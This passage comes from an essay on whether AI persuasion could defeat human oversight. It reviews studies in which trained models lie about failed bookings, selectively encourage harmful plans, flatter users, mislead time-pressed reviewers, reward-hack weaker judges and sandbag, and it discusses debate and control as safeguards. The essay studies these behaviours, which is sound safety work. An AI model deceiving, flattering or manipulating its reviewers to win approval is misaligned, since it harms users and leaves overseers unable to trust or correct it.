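No published experiment shows a model changing people's minds in conversation through an opaque strategy. The closest results come from altered images and simple laboratory games, where computers have shifted people's choices in ways that few would have guessed. When researchers have rewarded models for influencing people, the models have so far learned familiar tactics, such as flattery, lying and leaving things out. This is only weak evidence against opaque strategies, because researchers have done little to look for them.

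### Hard to find but easy to follow

In Wojtowicz's problem, a persuader picks true facts to push a listener's belief past a threshold. A fact that helps the persuader's case on its own can weaken it if the listener has already heard other facts.

An invented example, built like the puzzle in Grastien's proof, shows how. A listener gives every possibility a weight, and believes a claim in proportion to the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. Two possibilities that no fact can rule out weigh 54 each, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. It is also false in four rival explanations weighing 12 each, and true in six minor possibilities weighing 1 each. The weights add up to 162, and the possibilities in which the claim is true make up 60 of that.

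The persuader knows three facts. Fact A rules out the first and second rivals, fact B the second and third, and fact C the third and fourth. Each fact also rules out a different pair of the minor possibilities, so mentioning it has a small drawback.

| Facts the persuader mentions | Weight for the claim | Total weight left | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 162 | 37.0% |
| B | 58 | 136 | 42.6% |
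| A and B | 56 | 122 | 45.9% |
| A, B and C | 54 | 108 | 50.0% |
| A and C | 56 | 110 | 50.9% |

The persuader can get the listener above 50 per cent only by mentioning A and C and leaving out B, although B would have helped on its own. The right selection rules out every rival exactly once, and it is easy to spot among three facts but not among forty.

Wojtowicz compares the listener's job of weighing up an argument to checking a mathematical proof, which is far easier than finding one. This difference in difficulty may explain why people accept others' arguments even when all the facts are public. They could have built the same case themselves, but only with a great deal of work. Wojtowicz suggests that this is also why law, politics and advertising need so much skilled labour.

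A model could run searches that no human could follow, and a reader looking for strange tactics in its transcripts would still find only well-chosen facts in plain prose.

Persuaders can often choose favourable facts without such a search. A restaurant that wants to look popular can quote its best reviews, because each good review helps regardless of which others are quoted. Wojtowicz accepts that picking favourable examples is easy in some cases like this. Searching gives a large advantage only when the effect of one fact depends heavily on which others are presented, and nobody has measured how common that is in real arguments.

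### Pictures that mislead machines

An attacker can fool an image-recognition program with changes to a picture that people usually don't notice, or see only as faint noise. For example, the attacker can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would make the program more likely to answer "cat", then make all the changes at once so that it labels a picture of something else as a cat.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether these changes also affect people. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture and could look for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version to make programs more likely to label it a cat, for example, and the other to make them more likely to label it a truck. They asked people which looked more like a cat, even when the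 picture showed something unrelated, such as an omelette.

With the smallest change, two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, people picked the image altered towards the answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program that was not used to design the images picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. Larger changes had more effect on people.

Other researchers had doubted that people and programs share this weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people seldom agreed with programs about misleading images, and that agreement fell almost to chance after controls for details of the experimental design. People seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking two questions about the same pair of pictures. People tended to pick one version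 as more like a cat and the other as more like a truck, so they were not just choosing whichever looked odder.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to an opaque influence on people. Nobody could tell by looking at the picture which way it would shift their judgement, and the researchers can explain the effect only in general terms, by saying that people, like programs, are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns.

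But the changes had little effect except when people had no other reason to choose one picture over the other. When people had to name what an altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the largest changes in these experiments. A voter who already has reasons to prefer one candidate is in a very different position from someone who has to choose which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat.

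An attacker also has far fewer ways to alter text than a picture. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 numbers, each of which can change by an invisible amount, while a 200-word message has only 200 words to change, and a reader can see every change. A persuader with a video avatar would have more options, because it could alter the face as well as the words. Veerabadran and colleagues worry about something like this, but they have only shown that subtle changes can make a picture look slightly more like a cat, and they point out that nobody knows whether such changes could make a politician look more trustworthy.

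### Steering people in simple games

Larger effects come from games in which a computer controls what happens after each choice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict how people play a game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program to steer this simulated player, and tested that program on real people.

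| Game | What the program controlled | Result with real people | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares and hope for a smiley face | When each square would pay out, with exactly 25 payouts for each | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against an even split of 50% | Gave the other square its payouts when people were unlikely to choose it |
| Press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one | The order of the shapes | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in a random order | Put more of the rare shapes late in the game |
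| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | The program earned more than a partner who repaid at random | Repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round |

Both squares had the same number of payouts, but players could not see the payouts they had missed, so the target square seemed better. When the program aimed for a fair outcome in the investment game, it also reduced the gap between its earnings and the investor's.

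Dezfouli and colleagues worked out all of these tactics by watching the program play against simulated people. One of them, building up trust before taking the money, is common among con artists. The games also differ from persuasion, since the program used no words and worked partly by rigging what people's choices earned them. A chatbot can influence people's rewards to a lesser degree by choosing what to praise.

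### What models learn when influence earns a reward

In experiments so far, language models trained by trial and error to please or persuade have mostly found familiar tactics, though such training might also lead them to strange ones.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one task, a tool for booking trips failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, the model played a therapist, and users told it about plans such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no change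 in that model.

When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, asking one, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This result should interest people who expect opaque strategies, because training moved to a subtler tactic once the obvious one stopped working. If developers kept blocking the tactics they recognised, the model might eventually be left with ones they didn't recognise. But the change observed here was small, from lying to asking leading questions.

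In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues study a model that usually can't tell which users want flattery. They trained it on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

Before this training, when readers had judged a poster at fault, the model told the poster they were not in the wrong in about 34 per cent of cases. Each extra 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. The model became more likely to approve of everyone, although it still distinguished good behaviour from bad as well as before. The figure rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who did not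 (13 points).

Standard benchmarks for flattery and empathy also did not detect this change. Telling people they are right is among the easiest forms of influence to understand, but researchers can overlook even a familiar tactic if they measure the wrong thing.

Models can also learn to persuade without flattering or lying. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their training on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, which describes how an informed sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver by choosing what to reveal. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. A prosecutor commits in advance to a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability

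0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 50 per cent.

The judge convicts everyone the test flags, which is 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the test works.

Cheng and You rewarded a small model for moving another model's opinion on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of argument, its average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against two kinds of listener it had not trained on, though much less against one of them. When the researchers classified the messages of various models, the most common strategies were offering evidence, appealing to credibility and stressing the impact of a decision.

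That classification can't rule out strange tactics, because it was done by another model using a list of known strategies, and that model would have had to file an unfamiliar tactic under a familiar heading. The listeners in all three training experiments were also models, so none of the trained models could have earned a reward by exploiting a weakness that only humans have. People took part in Cheng and You's work only to judge whether the simulated listener changed its mind believably. Hackenburg and colleagues did use data from real listeners for their persuasion post-training, and that led models to make more factual claims.

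### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some people have developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots. If chatbots can cause this without anybody intending it, perhaps they can already influence people's judgement in a way that people don't understand.

Cases of psychosis involving AI seem to be rare. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, but such cases were unusual among the 215,712 mental health patients whose records were searched. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs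 of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people if it had 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because people also become psychotic without using chatbots.

The chatbots' messages in these cases are not hard to understand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot professed love or close friendship and misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

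Flattery could mislead even someone who reasons well, as one AI's repeated hints could mislead the politician in the earlier example. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everything is not evidence, but a user who treats each agreement as new evidence will soon be nearly certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of this process, in which flattery can make even a perfectly rational user increasingly confident in a false belief.

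Developers' training methods make such flattery likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing models for users' well-being, argues that human raters reward affirmation, so models learn to treat support and agreement as the same thing. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. The paper also describes families who read the conversations afterwards and could see how ordinary words of support had become evidence for the delusion.

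Many of the people affected were vulnerable for other reasons. The girl in Aquilina's report had a fever and had not slept for a week when she reached hospital. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the cases occur when personal vulnerability and intensive use combine with the chatbot's flattery and false statements.

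This explanation is plausible but unproven. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review for psychiatrists, points out that the reports show only that delusions and heavy chatbot use occurred around the same time. Someone who is becoming ill may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. Researchers also don't know how much exposure is dangerous, since the case reports collected in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) often lack a systematic measure of use.

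Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that 61 per cent of the cases at Vanderbilt were patients in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may have tipped some of them into an illness they would otherwise have avoided. But these patients could still have been vulnerable beforehand, because a first episode often follows years of undetected risk. It also tends to come in early adulthood, when people may use chatbots more. Hospitals could learn more by checking whether cases rose while an unusually flattering model was in use and fell after it was withdrawn.

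Even if chatbots cause many of these cases, the delusions would not be good evidence for opaque strategies. Flattery, long contact and vulnerability are enough to explain the known cases, and much of the content comes from the user. A persuader would need to produce a belief of its own choosing, which Barnes notes in *Risks from AI persuasion* seems much harder than producing a delusion to which a damaged or drugged brain is already prone. A chatbot that could reliably produce a belief about whom to trust would not need to produce any others, and Barnes suggests that this belief may be an exception because it is close to these natural delusions.

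### Where the practice would come from

A model that starts from human writing is unlikely to find an opaque strategy without a lot of practice on people or a very accurate simulation of them. Barnes estimated that $100 million, which a large AI company could afford, would buy five million hours of people's time at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

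Whether 30 million chats would be enough depends on how the strategy works. With the noise assumed in the earlier example, a company needs about 9,800 listeners per strategy to detect a one-point difference and 11 to detect a thirty-point difference. So it could test about 3,000 strategies for one-point differences, or 2.7 million for thirty-point differences.

Now suppose the strategy has five steps with a hundred options each, which makes 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. If only one combination works and the others do nothing, the company has less than a one in 3,000 chance of finding it in 2.7 million trials. But if each correct step adds a point by itself, the company can test the 500 options separately with about 4.9 million chats. The budget is therefore ample if partly correct versions of the strategy work a little, but far too small if only the complete strategy works.

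The chats would also have to measure whether people really change their minds and stay persuaded. Barnes points out that asking people what they think straight after a conversation is easy, but they may not mean what they say, and finding out whether they still think it later takes much more effort. If the differences between strategies fade as much as the AI effect did in the expert experiments, from 12.9 points to 1.9, a company needs (12.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many listeners to compare strategies by their lasting effects.

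Some people in online debates expect good data on persuasion to stay scarce. They argue that models learn about people mostly by reading, which teaches them to predict what someone will say but not how to change it. Hiring people for models to practise on is expensive, and practice against other models may not carry over to humans. On this view, even very advanced AI could have rather poor social skills.

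The opposing view is that companies already have more data than they could buy. Some users tell a chatbot that it has convinced them, and others buy what it recommends. A company could train on either signal without paying anyone to talk. This seems right for shopping and keeping people in conversation. It is less convincing for politics, which comes up in only a small share of chats, and for anything as rare as betraying an employer, where a model would have very few examples to learn from.

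Simulated people would cost much less than real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues relied on them because training directly on humans was "unfeasible", even for a game with two squares. Their program steered the simulated players to the target 76 per cent of the time and real people 70 per cent, so most of its skill transferred. But a version trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the simulated humans to the target only 58 per cent of the time. A program can therefore become very good at steering a simulation but do worse with people if the simulation doesn't learn as people do.

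Their method has another problem that matters more for opaque strategies. A simulation is least reliable in situations unlike those in its data. The researchers had records of hundreds of people playing almost the same game, but for a strategy that no human has tried, the simulation would have to predict people's reactions without any records of them.

### What it means that nobody has found one

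A failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Suppose someone gives opaque strategies a 50 per cent chance of existing. If the work so far had a 90 per cent chance of revealing them, its failure should lower that figure to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the work had only a 10 per cent chance, the figure should fall to about 47 per cent, which is hardly any change.

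The lower figure seems closer to the truth for strategies that only a superintelligence could find. Governments have looked for extreme methods of control before, most famously in the CIA's MKUltra programme, and had little success. But Barnes does not think MKUltra was very careful, and its researchers had nothing like a language model. Also, no published experiment has trained a model over many rounds on the lasting reactions of millions of people, and a company that found something powerful that way might keep it secret.

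The evidence is stronger against opaque strategies that are powerful and easy to find. If any model had tried a wording that moved ordinary people by thirty points for no visible reason, it would have stood out in experiments with tens of thousands of conversations. Advertisers, preachers and interrogators have also had strong reasons to notice such an effect. A weak opaque effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and could even explain part of the reward model's unexplained gain in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

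## What the dispute means for checking AI systems by human judgement

Developers train and test language models partly by asking people whether they approve of the models' output. The dispute about persuasion therefore matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that can persuade reviewers to approve bad work makes this check unreliable, and it doesn't need a strategy that people can't understand to do so. But if people can understand its methods, better checking might still catch it.

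### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky makes the most pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which lists reasons to expect disaster from AI much smarter than people. Two groups of points, which he calls "central difficulties", are relevant to human judgement.

Some of the problems arise in training. Rewards from human reviewers are not a reliable sign of good behaviour, because a system can also earn them by deceiving or replacing the reviewers. Reviewers also make predictable errors. A system that learned exactly what they reward would learn those errors too, and would score best by producing outputs that reviewers overrate.

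The other group concerns inspection. A powerful AI considers options that people would not think of, and it acts in a world that people only partly understand. In the essay's usual example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets someone to mix the resulting proteins, which then build tiny machines. Nobody could tell this by reading the sequences. Yudkowsky also expects the AI to reason with concepts that would not translate into human ones, so looking at its reasoning might not help either.

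In a later point, Yudkowsky applies the air conditioner example to the human mind and concludes that "the human operators are not secure systems".

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People decide whether to approve a powerful AI's work by inspecting it.
2. The work takes effect in a world they only partly understand, so inspection cannot establish its consequences.
3. They cannot rely on the AI's reasoning instead, because its concepts are alien and it can choose what to show them.
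4. An AI trained to win approval can do so by convincing people as well as by doing good work.
5. It can convince even careful reviewers who expect manipulation, by means they would not recognise. **This premise needs opaque strategies.**

Conclusion: human approval cannot show that a powerful AI's work is safe.

If AI systems have no opaque strategies for persuasion, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting anything whose effects they can't establish. Ordinary persuasion would struggle to make several reviewers all abandon that rule, but an opaque strategy might do so without anyone seeing why. Yudkowsky also has an objection that doesn't depend on persuasion. He argues that any work powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs would rely on things people don't know, so reviewers who approved only what they fully understood would have to reject it.

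### Christiano's reply and Hubinger's account

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts much of the argument. For example, he thinks there is probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily clever AI maximise.

Christiano calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" that AI systems will be very alien and will understand many things that people do not. He thinks they might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and might build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiments that a human scientist would recognise. Since they are fast and cheap to run, they could transform the world before they needed superhuman understanding of much of it. Christiano also claimed that they would have made human work on alignment obsolete by then, but withdrew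 this after a reader objected.

Christiano also thinks people can check much more than Yudkowsky allows, because in almost every field of research it is far easier to verify a result than to produce it. This is a good answer for something like a new battery, which engineers can test for months before anyone sells it. It is weaker for plans whose harm would take many years to appear, a difficulty he lists himself. Researchers are also used to checking for honest mistakes, which are usually easier to find than deliberately hidden flaws.

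Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether AI will become highly capable at research or at manipulation first. Yudkowsky seems to expect that an AI capable of decisive research could already manipulate people very well. Christiano thinks either skill could come first, but leans towards research because developers will train models and give them tools to do it. Models have since beaten experts at persuading strangers in text chats. This does not settle which will come first, because changing a stranger's opinion on a policy is much easier than getting a trained reviewer to approve something dangerous.

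Christiano grants in a footnote that an AI might tamper with the evidence people see by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning totally unfamiliar to them. People might then not recognise the tampering even after examining the AI's plan for a very long time. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about how likely this is and how soon it would matter.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how human oversight could fail without alien concepts or manipulation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he explains that a system less clever than its reviewers is fairly easy to oversee, because they can read a record of what it did, identify the problem and fix it. A cleverer system may do things too complex for them to understand, with problems too subtle to catch, so they no longer know what to fix. Hubinger thought this had not really happened yet. Reviewers needed help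 from other models with some records, but only because the records were so long.

One reader replied that developers could proceed in small steps, with each aligned model helping to check a successor that is only slightly cleverer. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but worried that a misaligned model might sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. Small risks would then add up. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success and nobody can repair a failure later, the chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

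### How training on approval rewards convincing answers

To train a language model on human feedback, developers have people compare or rate its answers, and usually train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, which copies the reviewers' tastes and mistakes.

Suppose a model gets a share q of its answers right, and reviewers approve a share a of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is

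q × a + (1 − q) × w.

So the model can earn more approval if it gets more answers right or if its wrong answers become more convincing. The table assumes that half of its answers are right and that reviewers approve 80 per cent of those.

| Share of wrong answers that reviewers approve | Approval rate now | If 60% of answers are right instead of 50% | If reviewers approve 10 points more of the wrong answers |
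|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| 60% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The second row shows that the problem can reinforce itself. Once wrong answers have become more convincing, getting more answers right raises approval less than it did before, while making wrong answers even more convincing raises it as much as before.

The model's answers vary, and some of the wrong ones happen to include a confident tone or an invented statistic. Reviewers approve those more often, so training makes them more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

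Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
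|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Reviewers made more mistakes on the programs written after training, even though they spent slightly longer on them and tested them slightly more.

The tactics were easy to understand once the researchers looked for them. The reading model cherry-picked quotations, invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests reviewers tended to try. In one example, the program it wrote before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the one it wrote after training passed only 26.8 per cent, but the reviewer rejected the first and accepted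 the second.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, and those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused most of the problem. The models were small by current standards and the reviewers were in a hurry. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a careful expert would miss an error today, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

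A model can also learn to win approval for wrong answers when the reviewer is a program. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a Google Gemini model for mathematical solutions that a weaker model approved. As training continued, approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. Without an answer key, the developers would have seen only the rising approval.

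Users' tastes could have a similar effect, since training on their approval encourages flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. This raised the models' error rates on important tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points and made them agree with false beliefs more often. In another study, 11 models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred this validation.

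### Whether people learn to distrust a misleading model

Whether reviewers notice over time that a model keeps misleading them depends on whether they learn the right answers, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In a fifth conversation, the AI argued against an answer that the student had got right. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95 per cent.

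| | AI was right the first four times | AI was wrong the first four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% gave up their correct answer | 21% gave up their correct answer |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% gave up their correct answer | 48% gave up their correct answer |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so there was no sign that students who never learned the right answers came to distrust the AI that misled them. The top row shows that feedback can also backfire, since an AI that had earned students' trust could use that trust to get one false claim accepted, like the politician's adviser in the earlier example.

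Among students without feedback, the AI was more persuasive when it was right. In the early conversations where it disagreed with the student, it won agreement 81 per cent of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. A reviewer who approved 48 per cent of wrong answers would still be a weak safeguard. Professional reviewers would probably do better than these students, who had little at stake, but in the cases that worry Hubinger, professionals would not learn the right answers either.

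### Debate as a check

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way for a weak judge to check stronger models. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out.

For example, two models might disagree about the sum of a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks each model for the totals of the first half and the second half. Because the models disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks that half and repeats the question. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

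In theory, a limited judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if the debate is long enough. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes this result but argues that research on oversight should focus on learning. Even if a judge could certify a right answer, training may not produce a model that finds one. Many real questions also can't be split up as neatly as a sum, and a judge who misjudges the final step will still pick the wrong side.

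Two experiments have compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technical developments, such as research on mirror-image life.

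| Claims and judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Science and technology, non-experts | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, non-experts | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but the adviser made people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 less accurate. Debate probably worked better because an opponent can bring up what an adviser leaves out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in earlier experiments with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

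The second experiment is less impressive than its 16-point gain makes it look. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the debate group started below chance and finished only modestly above it. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged a single adviser. With groups that small, the final 9-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 15 points. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

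Familiar rhetorical tricks can also affect how people judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. These tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

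This is a fair warning, but the experiment put debate at a disadvantage. The researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. An opponent that could respond might reduce the effect, though nobody has shown by how much.

### When the judge is a weaker model

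People are too slow to judge every answer in training, so developers would probably use a weaker model to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on tests of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. One model solved programming and logic problems while another criticised its answers. Criticism helped in three pairings, mostly because judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was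 no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. The pattern is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The more a weaker judge favoured the solution, the more reward the first copy earned and the less the critic earned. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

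This worked only when the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The models in the British experiments also lost their lead over human experts when they had to write less. In both cases, people can easily understand why length helped, and a word limit solved much of the problem. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly.

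Yudkowsky also objects that sufficiently clever AIs would cooperate with each other against the judge. Christiano replies that debate need not depend on the AIs' goals, because developers can keep training until they find a model that raises compelling objections to the other AI's proposals. That works as long as the judge can tell a compelling objection from an empty one. An opaque strategy would undermine it, because a debater might win with words that seem harmless, and the judge might not believe an opponent's warning about them.

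### What remains if people can understand all persuasion

Even if there are no opaque strategies, the problem of unforeseen consequences is almost unchanged. Like Alice in the earlier example, the person who mixes the proteins could agree to do so for ordinary reasons without knowing what the proteins will do. Hubinger's problem also remains, because a reviewer can miss a subtle flaw even if nobody tried to hide it.

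Training a model on human approval would still reward answers for being convincing. Developers can reduce this effect where they can test the answers, but on some questions they may never find out which answer was right. If they ask philosophers to grade a model's moral arguments, for example, they will reward arguments that sound right to philosophers. Even a model with good intentions could then persuade people to adopt a mistaken moral view.

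Careful checking could still catch a model that persuades people only through better wording, information and personalisation. Suppose an auditor has a 30 per cent chance of spotting each misleading argument, independently of the others. A model that misleads people ten times then has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A model that misleads people only once would still escape 70 per cent of the time, and one success could be enough if the decision is irreversible. If the strategy is opaque and the auditor has no chance of spotting it, checking more arguments would not help.

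## The risks, warning signs and safeguards that each view predicts

The three views lead to different advice about which warning signs to watch for and which safeguards to use, because a safeguard that works against one kind of persuasion may be useless against another.

| | If opaque strategies exist | If ordinary gains are enough | If persuasion has a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How ability grows | Perhaps in a sudden jump | Gradually and measurably | Slowly, levelling off near the best humans |
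| Most worrying case | A short conversation with one person who controls something important | Long or repeated contact with very many people | Talk combined with money, threats, fraud or hacking |
| Who gains power | Whoever has the first model that finds a strategy, or the model itself | Those who own or can afford the best models and reach the most people | Those who already have money, force or technical access |
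| Warning signs | People do what they had firmly refused to do, and experts who read the transcript can't say why | Larger effects in trials, more hours of use, less checking | More fraud and stolen passwords while persuasion scores stay flat |
| Weak protection | Average effects in trials, reading transcripts | Tests of single short conversations | Any test of talk alone |
| Best safeguard | Limits on contact and channels | Accuracy checks, limits on volume, disclosure, rival sources | Payment controls, computer security, approval by several people |

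### Why the warning signs differ

If an opaque strategy worked only in its complete form, persuasiveness would probably jump suddenly. If weaker versions also worked a little, trials would show a gradual increase in persuasiveness that nobody could explain.

Trials would give little warning of a strategy that works on only a few people. Suppose it moves one person in 500 by 90 points and has no effect on the rest, so the average effect is 0.18 points. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, and the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points, which would hide the effect. Researchers might learn more by interviewing the four or so people who moved 90 points, though some of those shifts could be errors, because a few people in any trial misread the scale.

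Evaluators would see no effect if the model used a persuasion strategy only when it had something to gain. OpenAI made this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, a research category in 2025.

If better wording, information and personalisation are enough, researchers should be able to detect the risk early, because each new model would be somewhat more persuasive than the last. But the most important warning signs may appear outside the laboratory, in how many hours people spend with chatbots, how often they ask about money or politics, and whether they check the answers. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of this information.

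If persuasion has a low ceiling, flat scores on persuasion tests could be falsely reassuring. A model that can't talk a clerk into making a payment might still forge an email from the clerk's manager, offer the clerk a share of the money, or threaten to publish an embarrassing photograph. Forgery depends more on a convincing email than on skill in conversation.

A model may also need little persuasive skill to get secrets out of people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes games in which the UK government's AI Security Institute studied 16,000 people. Players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen calls the models superhuman at extracting it. The players had much less to lose than staff who guard real secrets, but one careless answer from such staff could be enough for a thief.

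### Who would gain power

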